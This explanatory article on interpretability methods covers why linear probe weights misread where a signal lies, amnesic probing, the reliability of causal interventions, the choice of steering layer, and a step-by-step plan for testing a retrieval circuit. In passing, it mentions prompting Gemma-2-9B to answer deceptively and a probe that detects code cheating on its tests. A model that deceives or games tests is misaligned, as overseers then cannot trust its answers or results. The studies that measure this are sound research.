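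In real data, prompt wording can act as x₂. On AttriWiki, a feature that detects repetition of the answer would have very little noise, which would explain why the probes lost accuracy on decoys. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compared its best probe, which scored 0.97, with a classifier that used only surface features of the prompt and scored 17 points lower. Comparisons like this show how well the wording alone predicts the label, but the probe may also be using other features that the model does not use.

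### Weights do not show where a signal lies

A probe can even give more weight to a head that carries only noise than to one that carries the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* gives an example with two measurement channels. The first averages +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages zero in both. Their noise is negatively correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so adding some of the second channel to the first cancels part of the noise. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

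The paper calls such a weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear classifier, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to its length. With the noise covariance above and the filter (1, 2), the result is

(1.02 · 1 − 0.30 · 2, −0.30 · 1 + 0.15 · 2) = (0.42, 0)

The zero is correct because the second channel has no signal. The same calculation turns the weights (1, 4) from the example with two heads into (1, 1). The paper warns that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut out the wrong tissue. Similarly, a researcher who uses probe weights to choose which heads to ablate could choose the wrong ones.

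The gap between filters and patterns is large in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the pattern and the difference of means pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moved gradually from a filter to the difference of means on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, and its results improved steadily along the way.

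The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the classes. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated it for six properties, using pairs of modified and unmodified prompts. In Qwen3-235B, 96% of the variation among the six directions lay along a single axis, which the paper interprets as a signal that the prompt had been modified. The trained probes had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, so they separated the properties better. Because these vectors are filters, the fact that they are nearly perpendicular does not show that the model stores the six properties in separate places. If a source dataset compared prompts that have a passage with prompts that have none, its difference of means might similarly represent little more than whether a passage is present.

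### When the right feature is enough

In the example with two heads, the probe relied on x₂ because doing so made it more accurate. One might expect it to ignore x₂ if x₁ already predicted the label perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this need not happen. Their result rests on five assumptions:

- The activations are frozen, and the features that represent the property are separate from all the others.
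- The right features alone allow a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
- For the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the right features, some combination of the other features also predicts the label.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.
- The data are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant term.

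Under these conditions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the wrong features. Four invented prompts show why:

| Label | Right feature | Wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.5 |

The sign of the right feature always matches the label, while the sign of the wrong feature matches it half the time, which is chance. A probe that uses only the right feature has a margin of 1, because the nearest examples have values of 1 and −1. But on those two examples, the sign of the wrong feature also matches the label. With weights of 1 on the right feature and 0.5 on the wrong one, they score 1.25 and −1.25. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, 1.12, gives a margin of 1.12. The other two examples are farther away, at 2.46. No straight boundary through zero has a larger margin, so the trained probe gives the wrong feature half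 as much weight as the right one.

The proof generalises this trade. If the weights on the right features shrink by 1%, the weight vector can keep its length by adding a component along the wrong ones equal to √(1 − 0.99²), or about 14%, of that length. A small enough shift therefore increases the margin on the nearest examples, and the other examples are far enough from the boundary to lose a little margin without becoming the nearest. The difference of means would avoid the error in this example, because the wrong feature averages zero in both classes.

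The assumption about training is less restrictive than it may seem, because logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum margin if a linear probe can separate its training examples perfectly and training continues long enough. A penalty or early stopping changes the weights. The theorem also guarantees only that the weight on the wrong features is not zero, so it might be too small to matter.

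Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that did not rely on these assumptions. In one, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa judged whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" or "never", but they trained the classifier on data in which the presence of such words never varied, so that it would not use them as a clue. They then trained a probe to detect these words, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated these two steps many times.

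Removing what the probes found lowered the classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data. If the probes had found only the negation words, accuracy would not have dropped, so they had picked up features that the classifier needed for its own task. In amnesic probing, such a drop counts as evidence that a model uses a property, which here would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

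A source probe could cause the same false alarm. If birthplace questions were more common among the contextual prompts in its training data, the probe direction might also encode what the question asks for. Removing that direction could make the model answer incorrectly even if the model never used the signal that distinguishes the prompt from the weights.

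## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the method that can raise this false alarm and applied it to BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the last layer's activations, removed the probe's directions from those activations, and repeated both steps until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations.

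One control removed the same number of random directions. A second gave BERT back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If word prediction then recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
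|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it in the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that an accurate probe can find information that the last step does not use.

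The largest effects in the table are the least trustworthy. To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, leaving only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the removals and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of them. They then tried a gentler method that removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. Removing 45 such directions for the detailed parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. Restoring the correct labels brought it back to 97%. BERT therefore uses parts of speech in its last layer, but most of the original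 drop to 12% came from removing other information.

### Complete and selective interventions

A removal can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failures with validation probes. They train these on separate data in which the target property and a bystander property are uncorrelated. For a property with k possible values:

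completeness = 1 − k / (k − 1) · distance(target probe's output, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − distance(bystander probe's output before, its output after) / largest possible distance

reliability = harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Selectivity here is unrelated to the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Suppose someone tries to remove information about an answer's source, and a validation probe still gives "from the prompt" a probability of 70%. The distance from 50% is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6. If a probe for whether the question is about a person moves from 90% to 80%, selectivity is 1 − 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Reliability is then about 0.72.

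Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". In the last layer, the two methods that remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural had a completeness of only about 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.46. AlterRep, which changes singular to plural instead, used the same probes as one of the removal methods but had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods of changing the subject's number were more reliable than AlterRep.

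One explanation is that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the activations after a removal are unlike anything in the validation probes' training data. Some of the low completeness may therefore come from the probes' errors on unfamiliar activations. For source attribution, changing "prompt" to "weights" would similarly be easier to interpret than erasing both. Even a perfect score shows only that another classifier now reads the property differently, and the language model may read it in a way that neither classifier does.

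*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied these measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. The gap between decoding and use persists in current models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode a concept's broader category in all four models it tested. Intervening on the directions it found influenced the predicted words fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B, even though decoding accuracy there was reasonable.

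### Which parts of a probe direction matter

Removing a whole probe direction cannot distinguish the parts of it that the model uses from those that only the probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder. They gave Gemma-2-9B statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, instructed it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction at layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways:

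alignment with the probe = |w · d|

sensitivity of the output = average of |∂M / ∂f|

Here w is the probe direction, d is the vector that the feature adds to the stream, f is the feature's activation, and M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The derivative measures how strongly M responds to a very small change in f.

Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive. Two random lists of 100 features would share 0.6 on average, so the overlap was about twenty times what chance would produce. Still, 88 of the 100 features to which the output was most sensitive were not among those most aligned with the probe.

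Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Ablating 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply made its output incoherent.

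This comparison favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. The feature groups in Concept-Targeted Attribution had a similar advantage. The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

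A fairer test uses only information about the probe. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a feature whose activation is always zero adds nothing to the probe's score, however well its vector matches the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a mask that reproduces the probe's score from as few features as possible, using each feature's activation as well as its alignment. The table compares sets of 16 features.

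| How the features were selected | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 16% |
| Output sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 6% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0% |

Removing the mask's features changed nearly three times as many answers as removing those selected by alignment alone, and the two sets shared only three of their 16 features. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the mask's features. The probe's weights, combined with the activations, were thus a fairly good guide to what the model uses. The table also helps interpret the overlap of 12 in 100, because output sensitivity was no better than alignment at picking features whose removal mattered. Output sensitivity measures the response to a tiny change, which can differ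 a lot from the response to complete removal.

It is less certain which property these features carry. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers, a much smaller imbalance. Features that support the word "True" equally on every statement could also produce this pattern without representing truth. Setting each feature to its average activation could separate these explanations, because it would remove the information the feature carries about a statement but keep its constant support for "True".

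After a preliminary check, Tiwari and colleagues excluded a logistic-regression probe because its most important features depended on the penalty strength λ. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength they tried, but the top 30 features under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.07 with the top 30 under no penalty. A researcher who ranks attention heads by probe weight could likewise get a different list by changing a setting that barely affects accuracy.

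The other check measured how much of a probe's signal the autoencoder preserves. For a probe that detects code that cheats on its tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations preserved only 26% of the signal. Ablating the selected features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations. Tiwari and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about that probe. Their main result rests on one layer of one model.

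### Four claims about an attention head

Even when ablating a head damages an answer, what the head contributes may remain unclear. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four properties and tests each one separately:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- Decodability: a linear probe can read the task from the head's output.
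- Same-prompt repair: after ablation, restoring the head's normal output at some token positions restores the answer.
- Cross-prompt transfer: inserting the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

Quirke tested heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required adding hours to a time or subtracting them. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. On other kinds of question, the log probability fell by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer positions.

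All of this suggests that the head signals whether the model should add or subtract. To test that, Quirke inserted the head's output from an addition question into the model's run on a subtraction question. The log probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both questions required the same operation. Irrelevant answers also became more probable, so the inserted output had carried over something general about the other prompt rather than the instruction to add.

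A second control uses two prompts that require different computations but have the same answer. If inserting the head's output has a similar effect with these prompts, the head may be promoting a particular answer rather than a computation. A retrieval head is supposed to promote a particular answer, so here the control would help separate heads that carry "firefighter" from heads that carry the request for an occupation.

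None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests. In Qwen's arithmetic, one head matters mainly while the model is producing the answer, and restoring it at those positions reversed all the damage. This head had the largest effect of the five selected. Ablating all five made the model lose 9.2% of its exact answers on a larger set of arithmetic questions and up to 10% on other tasks. The head seems to support correct answers in general, although it had stood out for arithmetic in the first screening.

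Failed transfers are weaker evidence than successful ones would have been. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task. Quirke also checked whether the procedure can detect a transferable state that is known to exist. In Qwen, a known task vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, a transfer overrode an explicit instruction in one of three training runs. A head that fails the test on an explicit prompt could therefore still carry the computation in a form this method cannot transfer.

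Earlier retrieval experiments fit this distinction. Kahardipraja and colleagues used a few task heads to move a question into biographies that did not end with a question of their own. Variengien and Winsor overrode an explicit request, but they replaced the whole residual stream at the last position. Their result shows that a request can be moved between prompts, but not whether a small group of heads is enough to move it.

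### The best place to read and the best place to push

An intervention can also fail because it is in the wrong layer. Researchers often steer a model at the layer where their probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this habit on three models that process text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions and pushed the residual stream along emotion directions, one layer at a time, while the model wrote text. A separate classifier then judged how emotional the text was. Counting layers from zero, they found:

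| Model | Number of layers | Most accurate probe | Strongest effect of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

A push towards joy at layer 27 of Qwen raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, exactly as much as a push in a random direction. Wang and colleagues report that the effect was 26 times as large in the middle and later layers, but they got that figure by comparing a push at four layers with a push at one. A push at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27.

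The comparison is somewhat biased against layer 27, because it is the last layer and no later layer can process the effect of the push. The result for MiniCPM is also uncertain, because pushing towards joy had no detectable effect at four of its layers, so its best layer may be largely due to noise. Across layers, probe accuracy still correlated with the effect of a push at 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models, so the probes helped somewhat in choosing a layer, even though their accuracy peaks were misleading.

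Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found that the layer where a probe is most accurate is sometimes, but not always, close to the layer where changing activations helps most. In speech recognition models, they shifted the activations of speaker groups with many transcription errors towards those of groups with fewer. In Whisper, the probe for the speaker's sex was most accurate at layer 9, but shifting helped most at layer 23, and probe accuracy had no correlation with the benefit of shifting across layers. In HuBERT, the probe for age was most accurate at layer 13 and shifting helped most at layer 12, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across layers.

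They also recorded a push that succeeded only as measured by the probe. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, the probe on the next layer classified 8% of male speakers' recordings as female before the push and 99.87% after it. The share of wrong words rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the probe's classifications were almost back to normal.

Training may partly explain the mismatch between the layer where a probe is most accurate and the layers where steering works best. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. Diffusion language models generate text by gradually refining all of it instead of adding one token at a time. In one model, the probe was most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, steering worked best at layers 8 to 10, and the mismatch disappeared.

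Choosing the right layer still leaves the choice of direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a whole range of directions with the formula

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that takes account of the noise, as a trained probe does, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. So that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more, the paper compared them at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

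The choice of direction matters more for some concepts than for others. Pushing along the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of pushing along the difference of means for truthfulness, but 99–111% for sentiment. If a push along a probe direction fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property, unless the experimenter has also tried the difference of means and several layers.

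### Probes as a first filter

Despite these problems, probes can save a lot of work. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately on 200 prompts takes 204,800 runs of the model, plus 200 runs without ablation. Probing every head takes only the 200 ordinary runs, because each run produces the outputs of all the heads. Training the probes also takes little compute. If the probes narrow the heads to 50 candidates, ablating each of those separately takes another 10,000 runs.

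The results on accuracy give some support to this use. Features aligned with the truth probe were far more likely than chance to be among those the output was sensitive to, and Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probes can narrow the search in some settings. But relevance propagation takes little compute and measures influence on the answer directly, so a probe is worth using only if it finds important heads that such methods miss, or finds the same heads with less compute.

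A filter can also discard components that matter. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a white background. The model treats patches of the image as tokens and adds a summary token, from which it reads the count. In one experiment, they copied the activation at shape A from an image with shapes A and B into an image with only shape A.

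Copying the activation at shape A in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Shape A is the same in both images, so its activation must have contained something about the rest of the image. Linear probes at those layers recovered the total count from such patches poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer affected the count.

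Probes could read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers keep writing new information into the token, which would overwrite the effect of an early copy. Variengien and Winsor's early replacements in language models failed for much the same reason.

The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers because the patches there carried only a rough indication of the count, or carried it in a form that a linear probe could not read. The probes had to predict the exact count, from 1 to 10, while a copied patch only had to move the answer in the right direction. When the source image had three shapes, copying one patch into an image with a single shape raised the count to 2 but never to 3. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images. A filter based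 on linear probes would have rejected these middle-layer patches and kept the ones that no longer affected the answer.

In language models, it matters whether the unit is a head or a single neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ranked neurons in five models by the effect of ablating them and by how much information they carried about the label. The two rankings agreed on the best neuron in only one model. In four models their top neurons were in the same head, although in one of these the procedure had left only one head to choose from. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest ablation effect was no better at detecting retrieval than neurons drawn at random. In Qwen3.5-4B, where both rankings chose the same neuron, a detector built on it fell from an AUROC of 1.000 on the original data to 0.535 on records from a new source. Filtering heads therefore seems safer than filtering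 individual neurons.

An experimenter can estimate how much a filter misses by ablating a random sample of the heads it rejected, in groups so that backup heads do not hide the effect. If the ablation noticeably damages retrieval, the filter is too strict.

### A test plan for a retrieval circuit

Suppose a probe has picked out twenty heads in a language model as a circuit for retrieving answers from the prompt. The tests below start with the easiest to run and end with the one that supports the strongest claim.

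1. Write down the claim and set aside test prompts. The claim should name the heads, the token positions at which they act, and what they carry, such as the word "firefighter" or the request for an occupation. The test prompts should play no part in training the probe or choosing the heads. They should include cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory, cases where both agree, and questions without a passage.

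2. Check the probe itself. Compare it with a classifier that receives the text of both the passage and the answer, and test it on decoy passages. Then retrain it with several values of λ. If the probe passes, the experimenter may say that the source of the answer is decodable from these heads. If the ranking changes a lot with λ, the individual heads on the list have no special standing, even if the probe remains accurate. The two-feature example shows why neither result can establish that the model uses the heads.

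3. Ablate the heads as a group. Do the same with at least five random groups from the same layers, and with twenty heads chosen by their contribution to the answer's logit. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* offers a simple measure of specificity: the drop in the right answer's log probability on retrieval questions minus the average drop on three control tasks. Two of these keep the same record in the prompt but ask for something else, and one is arithmetic. If the probe's heads cause a large and specific drop, the model relies on them for retrieval on prompts of this kind. If the heads chosen by logit contribution do as much damage, the claim about the heads may stand, but the probe was unnecessary. If nothing happens, backup heads may have compensated, so the experimenter should ablate further heads along with the twenty before concluding that the model does not need them.

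4. Restore the heads by position. After ablating them everywhere, put back their normal outputs only at the passage, only at the question, or only at the last token before the answer. A head that brings the answer to the end of the prompt should do most of its work at the last token. If restoring it at the passage repairs the answer instead, it probably helps the model to process the passage, for instance by linking "he" to Tyson. A successful repair shows when the model needs the head, but not what the head carries.

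5. Replace what the heads carry. Patch in their outputs from the prompt that calls Tyson a teacher. A switch to "teacher" shows that the heads together carry enough of the occupation to decide the answer. As a control, insert outputs from a reworded prompt that still calls him a firefighter, which should change very little. An experimenter who replaces only a probe direction, and not the heads' whole outputs, also needs validation probes to check that the change is complete and selective. The effect of replacing the whole outputs should be at least as large. If it is not, the direction may be acting through a dormant pathway.

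6. Transfer the outputs between prompts with different questions. Repeat Variengien and Winsor's experiment with the heads' outputs alone, moving them from the question about Ana's city to the question about Tyson's job. The answer "Lima" would mean that the heads carry a finished answer, and "New York" that they carry only the request for a city. The control is a source prompt that also asks for a job. If the model still answers "firefighter", the experimenter can conclude little, unless the same method has succeeded in moving a known request against an explicit question.

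7. Amplify the heads by small steps. Plot the difference between the logits of "firefighter" and "boxer" against the factor, and mark the range that the heads' outputs cover on ordinary prompts. A rise within that range, larger than for random heads, supports the claim that the heads normally influence the choice. A rise that begins only outside it says little about normal operation. The test prompts should not all be close calls. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* pushed three models that had given a wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one, even a random direction corrected 6–9% of the errors.

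8. Test whether the heads are sufficient, taking all other activations from a prompt about someone with a different job. If the model still answers "firefighter", this and the ablation result together justify calling the heads a circuit for the task. A list of retrieval heads will probably fail, because it leaves out the earlier steps. Such a failure would not refute the earlier results. It would mean that the heads are one part of a larger circuit, which the experimenter could extend backwards by adding the components on which they depend.

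9. Repeat the ablation and the replacement on new material, and test the probe on it separately. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, the selected heads also contributed to retrieving two kinds of network data that had played no part in their selection. The detectors trained on those heads recognised the new kinds less consistently. On more natural prompts, they flagged all 25 cases of network retrieval but also 13 of 25 cases without it. The heads can therefore keep their role on new prompts while the probe that found them stops being a reliable sign of it.
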